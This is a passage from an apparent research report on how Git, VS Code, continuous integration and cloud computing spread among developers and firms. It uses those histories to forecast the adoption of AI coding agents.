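People at the edges of the profession were slower to adopt version control. In *Version control tools used for software development*, saranjeetkaur analysed surveys of research software engineers, who write code for scientists. The share using no version control fell from 24% in 2017 to 3% in 2022, but there were no data for 2019 to 2021, and the mix of respondents may have differed between surveys. In 2022, forty years after the early version control system RCS appeared, 17% of people learning to code still used no version control, according to Stack Overflow's *Asked and answered the results for the 2022 Developer Survey are here* (2022).

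Developers are adopting coding agents for the first time and also switching between them. JetBrains (2026) found that GitHub Copilot's share fell from 29% to 21% in a year, and that the share of Cursor, an AI code editor, fell from 18% in January 2026 to 12% by the middle of the year. By comparison, Subversion took about three years, from 2011 to 2014, to lose 40% of its share in the Eclipse survey. An agent holds little of a team's past work, so teams can drop one easily. The first adoption of version control would be a better match for the spread of agents as a whole, but surveys captured only the end of it. A forecast based on Git therefore relies on the pace at which developers replaced one version control system with another.

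### What pulled teams towards Git

Developers preferred Git well before most of them used it. Fowler (2010), in *Vcs Survey*, polled colleagues at the software consultancy Thoughtworks early that year. Of the 99 who replied, 65 rated Git best or equal best, and 20 gave Subversion that rating. In the Eclipse survey of the same year, 6.8% of respondents used Git as their main system. Consultants who follow tools for a living are not typical developers, but the sample alone probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

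Part of the delay comes from how groups decide. Suppose teams of nine switch to Git when at least five members prefer it, and members form their preferences independently. About 10% of teams will switch when 30% of developers prefer Git, and about 90% will switch when 70% do. Team adoption therefore trails individual preference at first and later overtakes it. If all nine members must agree, only 4% of teams will switch at 70% support. Real colleagues persuade each other, which would lead some teams to switch earlier and leave others more firmly opposed.

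The GNOME project, which makes a desktop for Linux, ran an actual vote of this kind. According to GitHub's *Gnome DVCS Survey*, the project asked 1,083 contributors in December 2008 to rank the available systems before a possible move, and 579 answered. Respondents mostly favoured the system they already knew, but Git had an advantage because it ranked second or higher among users of its rivals. GitHub sells Git hosting and so had an interest in this result, but the raw data were public and the analysis it quotes came from a GNOME contributor.

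GitHub was a large part of why developers adopted Git. Its founders began building it in late 2007 because there was no good place to host Git projects. Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for building websites, had moved there by mid-2008, and Tom Preston-Werner, one of the founders, recalled that the Ruby community followed very quickly. Google chose Git for Android in March 2009, so anyone contributing to Android had to use it too. Microsoft, which sold a competing system, added Git support to Visual Studio in 2013 and moved Windows development to Git in 2017.

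As more projects moved to Git, it became harder for the rest to stay with other systems. In *VCS adoption in open source projects (2020-08)*, mpoquet (2020) compiled by hand the dates when well-known projects changed systems, and warned that the dates probably contain errors. Most new projects had chosen Git since 2008, and most older ones had switched to it by 2020. By then GitHub and GitLab hosted only Git. Bitbucket started in 2008 with only Mercurial, a rival released the same year as Git. It added Git in 2011 and dropped Mercurial in July 2020. Popular online CI services such as Travis and Circle CI also worked only with Git, so Firefox's developers, who used Mercurial, had to build their own.

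Mercurial's defeat by Git shows how little individual preference mattered by the end. In *Beyond Git*, Ry4an Brase, a Google engineer, says he picks Mercurial for personal projects but would use Git if he started a company, to avoid having to retrain new hires or argue with them. Stack Overflow's engineers moved from Subversion to Mercurial, largely because a sister company could host it, but later gave in and switched to Git.

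Import tools and bridges made it easier to switch, and the bridges returned part of the decision from the team to the individual. In the *Git User's Survey 2011* (2011), 16.5% of 7,572 respondents said they used Git as a front end to another system. With such a bridge, a developer can work in Git without asking anyone while the team's server goes on running Subversion. GitHub offered the reverse from 2010, when it let people use Subversion programs on projects stored in Git. GitHub's *Sunsetting Subversion support* (2023) explains that customers could then move to Git first and change their working habits gradually.

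### What held teams back, and who still uses something else

Forrester thought that an organisation's choice of a standard version control system would last at least seven to ten years. If firms reconsider that seldom, only 10% to 14% of them choose a system in any year, so Git could gain no more than that share of firms annually even if all of them chose it. Git's gain of ten points a year in the Eclipse series roughly matches this, although the match may be a coincidence. Forrester also observed that suppliers were retiring several old products at the time, which pushed many firms into choosing at once.

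Large firms switched to newer version control systems later. In the 2009 Eclipse survey, Subversion's share was 41.3% among people at companies with more than 5,000 employees, compared with 57.5% overall. Two commercial systems were more common at these companies, with IBM's ClearCase at 9.1% against 3.8% overall and Perforce at 6.2% against 2.7%. So when Git was starting out, the biggest companies were often still using an older generation of products that they had paid for and built procedures around.

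Old records are one reason companies are slow to switch version control systems. Forrester noted that migrations tend to leave behind the metadata attached to each change. A bank that has to show an auditor who approved a change in 2006 therefore has good reason to keep the old system running or put off the move. Another reason is the size of the code base. Windows came to 300 gigabytes, too much to copy to every engineer's machine. Microsoft had to write software that fetched only the files each engineer needed, and few companies could do the same.

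Video game studios have a different problem, because much of a game consists of artwork, sound and animation in large binary files, which people can't merge line by line like code. Rob Oates, a games executive quoted in *Beyond Git*, says studios need a system that artists can use, that handles huge files, and that locks a file while someone is editing it. Perforce does all of this and remains close to standard in the industry. Programmers often prefer Git, but storing the art and code in separate systems would make it slower to adjust a game's feel. Google and Facebook built their own systems, drawing on Mercurial, because their code bases were too large for Git at the time.

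Most of the projects still outside Git are old. By January 2023 fewer than 0.02% of requests to GitHub's Git servers came through its Subversion bridge, and only about 5,000 projects received at least one such request a month. GitHub attributed the remaining use to inertia and to features that Git had lacked until recently, such as downloading a single directory. It closed the bridge a year later. SourceForge's *GitHub is Ending Subversion (svn) Support* (2023) reports a "high volume" of Subversion projects arriving on its own site, so some teams would rather change hosts than change version control systems. In Gartner's *What Version Control System (VCS) are you using for legacy projects?*, an undated and informal poll of 926 people, Git had 30% and CVS, which Subversion was meant to replace, had 22%. Git can reach a very high share of new work but a much lower share of old code, which is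 most of what large and regulated firms have.

### Visual Studio Code and other editors

Developers switched code editors faster than version control systems. In Stack Overflow's yearly surveys, the share of respondents using Visual Studio Code rose from about 7% in 2016, a year after its release, to 35% in 2018, 51% in 2019 and 71% in 2021. Growth then slowed sharply, with the share reaching 73.6% in 2024 and 75.9% in 2025, according to Second Talent's *Most used IDEs* (2026).

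VS Code did not displace its rivals the way Git displaced Subversion. Between 2018 and 2025, Visual Studio, Microsoft's older and heavier product, slipped from 34% to 29%, while IntelliJ IDEA, the main JetBrains editor, rose from 25% to 27.1%. Eclipse declined more. It was the most used editor among Java developers in 2014, with 48% in JRebel's report, but in Stack Overflow's broader sample it fell from 19% in 2018 to 7.1% in 2025. Problems with its quality may have started the decline. The Eclipse Foundation's 2013 survey found that satisfaction had dropped from 90% to 81% in a year, and that only 56% of respondents were using the new version, compared with the usual three-quarters. The Foundation blamed performance problems.

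Most programmers use several editors, so one editor can gain forty percentage points while two others barely change. In 2009 more than 80% of Eclipse respondents named a second editor. In Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey* (2025), the five leading editors received 184 answers per 100 respondents. The 75.9% for Visual Studio Code is therefore the share of respondents who use it regularly, perhaps only for a quick change to one file, and doesn't measure how much of their work they do in it.

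The wording of this question has also changed. The 2025 version covered "development environments and AI-enabled code editing tools", and respondents could tick all that applied (Stack Overflow, 2025). Only 26,143 people answered it, 53.3% of those who took the survey. Non-response has not improved since then, as fewer than half of respondents to Stack Overflow (2026) answered the question on attitudes to AI. People who complete a long list of editors are probably keener on tools than those who skip it. This would inflate the figures for newer products most, but it could not plausibly account for all of a rise from 7% to 71%.

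### Why an editor spreads faster than a version control system

Git and Visual Studio Code spread differently because more people have to agree to adopt Git. Price cannot explain the difference, since both are free, as was Subversion. Editors open the same files, so a developer can install a new one, try it on one task and go back to the old one the same day without any colleague noticing. A team that moves to Git has to convert its history, retrain everyone, and change the scripts that build and release its software, all at roughly the same time.

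The two curves differ most at the start. After one year, 7% of Stack Overflow respondents used Visual Studio Code, while only 2.4% of Eclipse respondents used Git after four. Visual Studio Code then gained about 13 percentage points a year between 2016 and 2021, against Git's ten in the Eclipse series, a small difference given how poorly the surveys match. This roughly fits the example of the nine-person team, where group decisions delay the start of adoption more than they slow its later growth. Git also had to wait for GitHub and for a version that worked properly on Windows, whereas Microsoft could put Visual Studio Code in front of millions of programmers from the beginning. With only one tool of each kind, nobody can tell how much of Git's delay was due to group decisions.

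Employers had limited control over which version control systems and editors their programmers used. In a survey by GitLab (2016), which sells Git hosting, 44% of respondents said they were free to select their own tools, and another 11% said they were told what to use and ignored it. Senior managers chose the tools for 19%. Forrester had seen the same pattern in 2009 with Subversion, which developers introduced with little or no support from the IT department. A firm's list of approved tools often did not match what its programmers used.

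### Editor extensions as a route for AI assistants

Visual Studio Code and the JetBrains editors accept extensions, small add-on programs that a developer installs from inside the editor. An extension can read the open files, add a panel and change the text. This lets the maker of an AI assistant skip the hardest step, persuading people to leave a tool they already like. GitHub Copilot spread this way. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *Which IDEs do software engineers love, and why?*, most respondents who used Visual Studio Code said they had Copilot inside it. Copilot is also used outside Microsoft's own editor. JetBrains found that 39% of Copilot users ran it in JetBrains products, among other places.

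Newer companies built their own editors. Cursor and Windsurf both use Visual Studio Code's open-source core, so Visual Studio Code users can switch without relearning the basics. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) reports that 18% of respondents used Cursor, 10% Claude Code and 5% Windsurf in the first year the survey listed these products. Cursor and Claude Code were already above the 7% that Visual Studio Code had a year after its release. Microsoft responded in June 2025 by making the code of its Copilot Chat extension public.

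Claude Code began as a command-line program, which shows that an agent can work without an editor. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that it was the most used agent among respondents in 2026, at 66%, with Copilot at 59%. JetBrains reported 39% for Claude Code and 21% for Copilot. Most of the difference is probably because the surveys counted different groups. Stack Overflow's percentages appear to cover only people who use agents, while JetBrains counted all professional developers.

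One person can install a coding agent in minutes, just as with an editor, but colleagues then have to review the agent's changes. A large firm may also want a say in which supplier sees its code. A survey by The Pragmatic Engineer (2025) found that small companies picked Cursor and similar tools, while people at large companies mostly used whatever their existing enterprise supplier provided.

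## How continuous integration spread

Continuous integration (CI) began as a practice that teams tried to follow and only later became a product they could install. Most adoption figures are based on use of the product. By 2016, some fifteen years after the first CI server appeared, about 40% of popular GitHub projects used a CI service. Research suggests that installing the tool often changed less than its promoters had promised.

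### From a team habit to a hosted service

Grady Booch, a software designer, used the term "continuous integration" (CI) in 1991 for producing a working version of a program at regular intervals. Extreme Programming, a development method based on short cycles and constant testing, then made CI one of its core practices. In 2000, a blog post by the consultant Martin Fowler brought the idea to a wider audience. His advice, as Zhao, Serebrenik and colleagues summarise it in *The Impact of Continuous Integration on Other Software Development Practices* (2017), included merging everyone's work into the main line every day, fixing broken builds immediately and keeping builds fast, most of which a disciplined team could do with a few scripts.

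CruiseControl, the first CI server, came out in 2001. Jenkins, originally called Hudson, became the best known of its successors. Teams usually had to install and maintain these servers on their own machines, which small volunteer projects had little reason to do. *Characterizing The Influence of Continuous Integration* (Rahman, Agrawal et al., 2018) reports that few practitioners used CI at first and that use grew after 2011, when Travis CI arrived. Travis CI ran builds on its own machines and was free for open-source projects. Once a developer added one configuration file, a green tick or red cross appeared beside each pull request. In 2019 GitHub opened its own CI service, GitHub Actions, so projects hosted there no longer needed an outside supplier.

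### Counting open-source projects

The main count comes from *Usage, Costs, and Benefits of Continuous Integration in Open-Source Projects* (2016), by Hilton, Tunnell and colleagues. They checked 34,544 of the most-starred projects on GitHub through the public interfaces of CI services and found that 13,910, or 40.27%, used CI. This is a minimum, because outsiders can't detect a Jenkins server on a private machine. Even hosted use was easy to miss. CloudBees, a company that hosts Jenkins, supplied a list of 1,018 GitHub projects that used its service, and only 256 of them mentioned it in their README files.

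Popular projects were more likely to use CI. About 540 projects made up the group with the most stars, and 70% of them used it, compared with 23% of the group with the fewest. CI may help a project become popular, or popular projects may need it more because strangers send them so many changes. CI use also varied by programming language, from 65% of Ruby projects to 20% of projects in Objective-C, a language for Apple devices.

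Hilton and colleagues also emailed developers in the organisations behind the 1,000 most popular projects. Of the 442 who replied, 92% used CI, compared with 70% of projects in the most popular group. Some respondents worked on several projects, but the researchers thought that CI users had probably been keener to reply. Surveys also show higher use of coding agents than project counts do.

Only about 35 respondents did not use CI, so their reasons are suggestive at best. Of these, 47% said the developers on their project were not familiar enough with CI, 44% had no automated tests for it to run, and 35% thought they committed too rarely to benefit. Fewer cited maintenance costs (21%) or set-up time (18%). The lack of tests is the reason most likely to recur with coding agents, because agents, like CI, will be harder to use in an old code base without tests.

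The typical popular project that used Travis CI adopted it about a year after the project began, and newer projects adopted it much sooner. In *An Analysis of 35+ Million Jobs of Travis CI*, Durieux, Abreu and colleagues (2019) collected every job the service ran between 30 September 2018 and 22 January 2019, from 272,917 projects, and measured how long each project had existed before its first build.

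| Year the project was created | Median wait before using Travis CI | Longest wait the data could record |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2.0 years | About 7 years |
| 2014 | 6.6 months | About 5 years |
| 2016 | 25 days | About 3 years |
| 2018 | 1.4 days | About 1 year |

The last column shows why the fall looks steeper than it was. The data include a project created in 2012 that adopted CI three years later, but not one created in 2018 that will take just as long. The trend is probably still real, because projects from 2016 had at least two years to adopt CI, and half of those that did took less than a month. A GitHub app had also begun to set up Travis CI automatically on new projects. Many new projects started with CI, much as new GitHub projects now start with coding agents, while established projects had to decide to add it. Durieux and colleagues counted only projects that used Travis CI,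 so their data cannot be used to update the 40% figure.

### CI inside companies

Company code is private, so evidence of CI use in companies comes from surveys. Hilton and colleagues cite an industry survey of 3,880 people in which 50% used CI. A decade later, *The State of CI/CD in 2026*, a JetBrains report described in Pogorelec's *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (2026), found that 83.4% of people who followed any DevOps practice had a CI/CD pipeline. DevOps means joining the work of writing software to the work of running it, mostly through automation, and "CD" means automatically preparing or releasing code that has passed its tests. The 83.4% excludes people who use no DevOps practices, so the share among all firms must be lower, and the two surveys are too different to give a growth rate.

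Companies did not adopt hosted services as widely as open-source projects had. According to Pogorelec, 72.8% of respondents to JetBrains' survey run their main CI system on their own premises or on cloud machines they manage themselves, and on-premises installations have reached their highest share in the five years that JetBrains has asked. The sample may exaggerate this, because *The State of CI/CD 2026 Survey Is Now Open* (2026) invited readers of the blog for TeamCity, JetBrains' own CI product, which is popular with firms that want to run CI themselves. Still, the reasons respondents gave, such as control over data and security, would also apply to most coding agents.

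Large firms rarely replace one CI system with another outright. In JetBrains' *The State of CI/CD in 2025* (2025; 805 participants), 62% used GitHub Actions for personal projects but only 41% in their organisations. Jenkins remained common in medium and large companies. *JetBrains Report Highlights Jenkins as a Popular CI/CD Tool in 2026* (Stern, 2026) quotes JetBrains data in which Jenkins still had 28%, just behind GitHub Actions. About 32% of organisations ran two CI tools and 9% ran three or more, often because they were partway through a migration that could take years. One respondent's team ran small checks in GitHub Actions but kept nearly all its builds on Jenkins. A survey that asks which tools a firm uses would count that team as an adopter of GitHub Actions.

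### Having the tool and practising CI

A project can have a CI service and ignore most of Fowler's advice. Its developers might work alone for three weeks before merging, or they might have no tests, in which case a passing build shows only that the program compiles. Paul Duvall, who co-wrote a CI textbook, argued that CI without automated tests should not count as CI. Durieux and colleagues classified Travis CI jobs and found that at least 59% ran tests and 8% only built the software. They could not tell what another 26% did.

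In the data collected by Hilton and colleagues, projects with continuous integration (CI) released software 0.54 times a month and projects without it 0.24 times. But the projects with CI already released 0.34 times a month before they adopted it, so about a third of the gap existed before adoption.

Zhao and colleagues followed established GitHub projects for a year before and a year after they adopted Travis CI, leaving out the month around the switch, when many teams were reorganising their code anyway. Some habits moved in the recommended direction. Merged changes shrank from a median of about 405 lines just after adoption to 263 a year later, and in 250 Java projects the typical build grew from 140 tests to 160 in ten months. After allowing for each project's size and age, the number of pull requests closed had been growing by about 3% a month before adoption and stopped growing afterwards.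 The time taken to close a pull request kept rising at the same rate as before.

This was surprising because faster testing should have led to faster decisions. Zhao and colleagues suspected that code reviewers had become the bottleneck, which CircleCI (2026) also reports among teams that write code with AI. However, Zhao and colleagues had no comparison group, so the projects might have slowed down even without Travis CI.

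The results were weaker still for companies. Rahman and colleagues compared 150 open-source projects with 123 proprietary ones belonging to a single firm, before and after each adopted CI. In the open-source projects, the typical monthly number of commits per programmer rose from 0.9 to 2.2, and their measure of closed bugs rose fivefold. Neither measure changed by a statistically significant amount in the company's projects. Programmers there worked on one another's files more often, but the increase was smaller than in open source.

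The researchers' explanation is that CI gives feedback only when someone submits a change, so programmers who commit rarely get little from it. They add that in many company projects a few people do most of the work whatever tools they have. Both explanations are plausible, but results from one firm may not apply to others. The open-source gains are also less certain than they look, because young projects often speed up for other reasons, and a simple before-and-after comparison attributes the whole speedup to CI. The study found that open-source commits grew larger after adoption, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that merged changes grew smaller.

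For the forecast, this means a tool can spread widely years before its users take up the habit that makes it useful. The company projects had the tool, and any survey would have counted them as adopters, but they had not taken up the habit. No study followed the same firms long enough to show how many years the gap lasts. Coding agents already show a similar gap, since about a third of the projects where Robbes and colleagues found agent files had no visible agent commits. A bank that has bought an agent licence for every programmer may be at the same stage, so a supervisor who wants to know how much of the bank's code agents write should ask about commits rather than licences.

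### Leaving Travis CI

Some projects also gave up CI. In *A Conceptual Replication of Continuous Integration Pain Points*, Widder, Hilton and colleagues (2019) looked for GitHub projects that had switched off Travis CI between 2011 and 2017. The great majority had no further commits a month later, so the researchers excluded them. The final sample of 6,239 projects contained 1,087 that abandoned CI, 352 that switched to another service and 4,800 that stayed. Because the researchers chose how many of the projects that stayed to include, the sample can't be used to estimate what share of users left.

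It also undercounts switching, since a project that moved to a private server looks as if it had given up. When Widder and colleagues asked developers directly, 54 of the 132 who answered had switched and 78 had abandoned CI. Their reasons differed sharply:

- 28 people left because Travis CI did not support something they needed, usually Windows software or Docker, which packages programs to run on any machine. Only four of them gave up CI.
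- 14 left because they had too few tests, and 12 of them gave up CI. One had adopted Travis CI in the hope that it would force him to write tests, and it had not.
- 17 wanted the same service across all their projects, and all but one switched.

CI habits also spread through shared contributors. A project that shared a contributor with one that had already left Travis CI had 1.83 times the odds of switching to another CI service, and 1.49 times the odds of abandoning CI, compared with a similar project without such a link. Users of coding agents might also switch or quit. A team whose agent handles its programming language poorly will probably try a competitor, while a team that has no way to check the agent's work may stop using agents.

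Travis CI eventually lost far more than a few hundred projects. In 2016 it served 90.1% of the CI-using projects that Hilton and colleagues could detect, though their method inflated this share by missing private servers. Travis CI is not among the eight products that Pogorelec names from JetBrains' 2026 ranking of CI tools in organisations, which GitHub Actions leads. Individuals had owned about 60% of the projects that Durieux and colleagues found on Travis CI, and GitHub Actions also led among personal projects in JetBrains' 2025 survey. Respondents to that survey often said they had picked a CI tool because it came with the service that already hosted their code.

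CI kept spreading throughout, but a count of Travis CI configuration files since 2016 would have shown a collapse. The same mistake is easy to make with coding agents, because the leading product has already changed and GitHub Copilot's share fell while the use of agents rose. A forecast should therefore track the whole category, and researchers who search for traces of agents have to keep adding new products to their lists.

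### AI inside the pipeline

A CI pipeline is one of the few places where an agent could act unattended on code about to reach customers, with the passwords needed to release it. That access is also why attackers target CI services. Pogorelec reports that 48.8% of organisations in the 2026 JetBrains survey use AI for at least one task related to CI/CD, but only 8% so far run AI-powered steps directly within a build or test. Most of the rest use it around the pipeline, to review code, repair tests or explain why a build failed. By contrast, JetBrains puts developers' weekly use of coding agents at 90%.

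AI use in CI/CD looks lower in earlier surveys, but the questions varied. In the 2025 survey, 73% of respondents used no AI in their CI/CD workflows, and in a separate JetBrains survey in January 2026 the figure was 78.2%, according to JetBrains' *AI in DevOps* (2026). The increase is more likely due to different samples than to developers giving up AI. By October 2026, about 51% reported no AI use for any CI/CD task, a broader category that includes work done outside the pipeline.

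The most common reason for not using AI in CI, given by 60% in the 2025 survey, was that its use or value there was unclear. A further reason, given by 36%, was distrust of the results, and 33% worried about data privacy. Security was named as an obstacle by 27% of large organisations and 9% of small ones. JetBrains argues that teams need a pipeline to give the same result every time, which a language model does not guarantee, and that they accept AI more readily where mistakes are easy to undo. JetBrains sells CI software and has an interest in presenting the pipeline as the check on AI, but the 8% figure is consistent with its argument. Teams appear to let agents write code long before they let them decide whether it is ready to release.

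## How firms moved to the cloud

Government statisticians have measured the spread of only one of the four earlier tools, cloud computing, by firm size and industry. Their figures show that large firms bought cloud services years before small ones. But many large firms began with hosted email and kept their most important software on their own machines for years, while start-ups could run everything in the cloud from their first day. Banks and government agencies also had to satisfy supervisors or security reviewers before they could move.

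### Small, medium and large firms in Europe

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks firms with at least ten workers whether they pay for cloud services. Its *Cloud computing services used by more than one out of four enterprises* (2018) reports that 19% did in 2014, 21% in 2016 and 26% in 2018. *Cloud computing statistics 2026* (2026), a compilation of official data by the marketing agency Searchlab, gives 41.0% for 2021, 45.3% for 2023 and 52.7% for 2025. The early figures include the UK and the later ones do not, but this makes little difference, since EUbusiness' *53pct of EU enterprises used paid cloud services in 2025* gives 17.8% for 2014 without the UK.

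The share rose by seven points in the four years to 2018 and by about 15 in the next three. Extending the 2014–2018 trend would have given a forecast of about 31% for 2021, ten points too low. The pandemic probably caused much of the jump, as office staff needed to reach their email and files from home.

*Half of the Businesses in Cyprus Use Cloud Computing* (Thiopoulou, 2026) gives Eurostat's latest figures for cloud use by firm size. In the table, the 2014 figures and the 2023 figures for small and large firms come from subtracting the published gains from later values.

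| Year | Small firms (10–49 workers) | Medium firms (50–249) | Large firms (250 or more) | Gap between large and small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 17% | – | 35% | 18 points |
| 2018 | 23% | – | 56% | 33 points |
| 2023 | 41.8% | 59.1% | 77.8% | 36 points |
| 2025 | 49.3% | 66.8% | 84.7% | 35 points |

Medium firms gained 12 points between 2014 and 2018, twice as many as small firms. The ranking was similar across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, where almost 40% of large firms, 27% of medium firms and 20% of small firms used the cloud in 2014 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2016). The gap between large and small firms later nearly doubled, though some experts had expected it to close considerably, and it has barely narrowed since. Two S-curves that start a few years apart produce this pattern, because the gap between them is widest while the early group is on the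 steep part of its curve. The gap should shrink once large firms approach their ceiling, if small firms have a similar ceiling.

Eurostat's method also favours large firms, because one department's subscription makes a company of 5,000 people an adopter. Including free services raises measured adoption. According to the Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia, 51.9% of Latvian firms used some cloud service in 2025, but only 44.1% paid for one.

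Firms with fewer than ten workers are even further behind. DBnomics' *Cloud computing services by size class of enterprise*, which lists Eurostat data, shows that 11.8% of such firms in Spain paid for cloud services in 2025. In Sweden, one of the leading countries, the share was 27.9% in 2017 and 32.3% in 2025. Very small firms there may therefore be close to a ceiling of about a third, perhaps because some two-person firms have nothing to put in the cloud.

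AI use shows a gap between large and smaller firms like the one for cloud services. According to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026), 55% of large firms and 19% of small and medium ones used AI in 2025, close to the shares that used cloud services in 2018. These figures cover all kinds of AI, most often used for analysing text, so they don't measure the use of coding agents.

### Industries and countries

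Cloud adoption varies more by industry than by firm size. In 2014, 45% of information and communication firms, the sector that includes software companies, bought cloud services, compared with 27% in professional and scientific services and between 14% and 20% everywhere else, according to Interoperable Europe's *Security risks limits growth of cloud services* (2014). By 2025 the information sector had reached 82.9% and professional services 67.4%. Searchlab lists real estate at 61.6%, manufacturing at 54.0%, wholesale and retail trade at 51.3%, construction at 47.5%, transport at 46.6%, and hotels and restaurants at 39.5%, still below the information sector's 2014 level.

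A firm's country mattered as much as its line of business. The share of firms using cloud computing rose from 65% in 2018 to 79.2% in 2025 in Finland, and from 8% to 17.8% in Bulgaria, the level the EU as a whole had reached in 2014. Adoption can also stall or fall. The share in Cyprus fell from 52.9% in 2023 to 51.4% in 2025, and the share in Sweden fell from 75% in 2021, according to Chronicle.lu's *33% of Luxembourg businesses used cloud computing in 2021*, to 72% in 2025. These small declines may be sampling noise, but they suggest that adoption among firms with ten or more workers will level off below 100% even in the richest countries.

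### The American figures

The US Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey shows a much weaker link between firm size and cloud use. *Digitalization, Cloud Computing, and Innovation in U.S. Businesses* (2022), a working paper from the US government's science statistics centre, analysed the survey's answers for 2017. Firms with fewer than ten workers used cloud services less than larger firms did. Above that size, the rate tended to rise with the number of workers, but the differences were within the margin of error. Industry mattered more, with over 60% of information firms using the cloud and less than half that share in farming, forestry and fishing.

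The weak link with firm size may come partly from which firms answered. The working paper used only clear answers, and firms that skipped the technology questions or replied "don't know" about cloud services were disproportionately large. The overall American rate is also hard to compare with Europe's. An earlier analysis of the same survey, which the paper summarises, found that 54% of firms bought at least one cloud service, about twice the EU's 26% a year later. That analysis left out firms with no use for the functions the survey covered, and the survey prompted people with a list that included billing and firewalls, which a European respondent answering one general question could easily have forgotten.

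### Why young firms differ from small ones

Neither set of figures separates start-ups from other small firms. Eurostat's series counts a 15-person software company founded last year the same as a 15-person roofing business founded in 1985. But age matters separately from size. Acemoglu, Anderson, Beede and colleagues (2022) studied a later round of the American survey, covering more than 300,000 firms, and found that the use of five advanced technologies, including cloud computing, was concentrated in large firms and in young firms.

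Cost explains much of the cloud's appeal to young firms. Niebel and Schomburg (2024), in *Cloud computing ICT investments and productivity*, describe how the cloud turns IT from a fixed cost into a mostly variable one, because a firm pays for what it uses instead of buying servers in advance. After Amazon began renting out computing in 2006, venture capital firms could put small sums into many more online start-ups and abandon the ones that failed.

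In a 2017 study of American manufacturers, described in the working paper on the Annual Business Survey, the economists Jin and McElheran tested whether cloud use helped young firms survive. They used spending on IT services as a stand-in for cloud use. Among young firms, this spending was associated with an annual failure rate about 5% lower, while traditional IT investment was associated with a rate about 5% higher. Among older firms, both kinds of spending were associated with fewer failures. The result does not prove that the cloud kept young firms alive, because better-run young firms may also be the ones that buy services. It does fit the economics, since a young firm that misjudges its needs can cancel a subscription but cannot easily resell its servers.

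A start-up can rely more on the cloud than a multinational that Eurostat counted as an adopter years earlier. The lag of small firms in Eurostat's data is therefore a poor guide to how start-ups will adopt coding agents. The information sector, which includes most firms that write software for a living, is a better guide.

### From hosted email to core systems

Eurostat also asks cloud-buying firms which services they buy, and their answers show the order in which firms moved. The table gives the share of these firms that bought each service.

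| Service | 2014 | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 66% | 69% | 85.2% |
| File storage | 53% | 68% | 71.5% |
| Office software | 34% | 53% | 71.7% |
| Hosting the firm's databases | 39% | 48% | 45.5% |
| Finance or accounting software | 31% | 38% | 58.2% |
| Customer management software | 21% | 29% | 27.9% |
| Computing power for the firm's own software | 17% | 23% | 28.2% |

Firms typically started with email because it works much the same way at every firm. A company could switch off its own mail server, and staff would notice little beyond a new login page. American firms also began with routine tasks. In the 2017 survey, billing was the most common use of the cloud, and data analysis, bought by 19.5% of firms, was the least common.

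Many firms next built new applications in the cloud and left their old ones where they were. A retailer launching a phone app, for example, had no old version to convert and no existing users to disrupt. Its developers could rent a server, try an idea and shut the server down. In 2025, 26.1% of cloud buyers rented platforms for developing, testing or releasing software.

The last programs firms moved were their core systems, the ones they cannot run without, such as an insurer's policy records or a bank's ledger. Many are decades old, and other programs depend on them in ways that nobody has fully written down. Engineers have to either copy a core system as it is, problems included, or rewrite it and risk losing a rule that a customer's contract depends on. They then have to transfer the live data without losing a transaction. A firm can't easily test the move on part of a ledger, the way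 an Iowa farmer could try hybrid corn on one acre. The savings are also smaller at first, because the firm has already paid for its own machines and has to keep them running throughout the move.

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new platform over one weekend. Many customers lost access to their accounts, some for weeks, and regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million. TSB was leaving its former owner's systems rather than moving to a public cloud, but any bank replacing its core systems takes the same kind of risk.

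Harder uses of the cloud are years behind email. In 2025, 52.7% of EU firms bought cloud services, and 28.2% of those rented computing power for their own software, or about 15% of all firms. Email had passed that level between 2016 and 2018. The comparison is imperfect because many firms have no software of their own to move.

Fear of a security breach held back some firms that were already using the cloud. In 2014, 39% of European firms using the cloud named this risk as the main limit on using more. American firms reported far fewer obstacles in the Census Bureau's 2019 survey. More than half named none, three in ten said the technology was not relevant to them, 6.9% cited cost and 4.1% cited security. But most American firms are tiny and have no core system that would worry a security officer.

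### How banks won approval

Eurostat's series leaves out the financial sector, so no comparable figure exists for banks. Chronicle.lu notes that financial firms generally keep their own software and hardware to limit risk. They also face rules that most other firms do not. In the EU the main ones are the European Banking Authority's recommendations on cloud services, in force from 2018, and the wider guidelines on outsourcing that replaced them in 2019. A bank that wants to use a cloud supplier has to work through several steps:

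1. It decides whether the function is "critical or important", meaning that a failure would seriously harm its business, its finances or its compliance with the law.
2. It assesses the risks before signing, including where the supplier will keep the data and how heavily the bank already relies on that supplier.
3. For critical functions, it negotiates a contract that gives the bank and its supervisor the right to inspect the supplier's premises, systems and records.
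4. It writes an exit plan for moving the function to another supplier, or back in-house, without interrupting service.
5. It enters the contract in a register and informs its supervisor about critical functions.

Cloud suppliers serve thousands of customers from shared buildings and were reluctant to admit each one's inspectors under the audit right. The guidelines let banks audit a supplier jointly and use independent certificates, although a bank cannot rely indefinitely on certificates alone for a critical function. Planning an exit is harder. A bank can move its email to another supplier fairly easily, but moving a ledger written around one supplier's database may take years.

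The rules demand more of banks for more important functions, so they slow the move of core systems far more than that of email. It is hard to say how much of the delay they caused. In Eurostat's data, which cover firms outside finance, only 28.2% of cloud buyers rent computing power for their own software, so banks would probably have moved their core systems late under any rules. Clear rules may even have helped slightly by letting cautious banks know what their supervisors would accept, though they arrived more than a decade after Amazon started selling cloud computing.

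Supervisors also worry about many banks depending on the same few suppliers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70% of the European cloud infrastructure market, according to Searchlab, and the share of European suppliers fell from 29% in 2017 to about 15%. Exit plans are less useful when there are only two other large suppliers, and one outage could hit dozens of banks at once. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets financial supervisors directly oversee the most important technology suppliers. In June 2026 the EU said that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as "gatekeepers", which would bring extra duties under its competition rules for large platforms (EUbusiness, *Microsoft, Amazon Cloud face new scrutiny under EU internet rules*, 2026).

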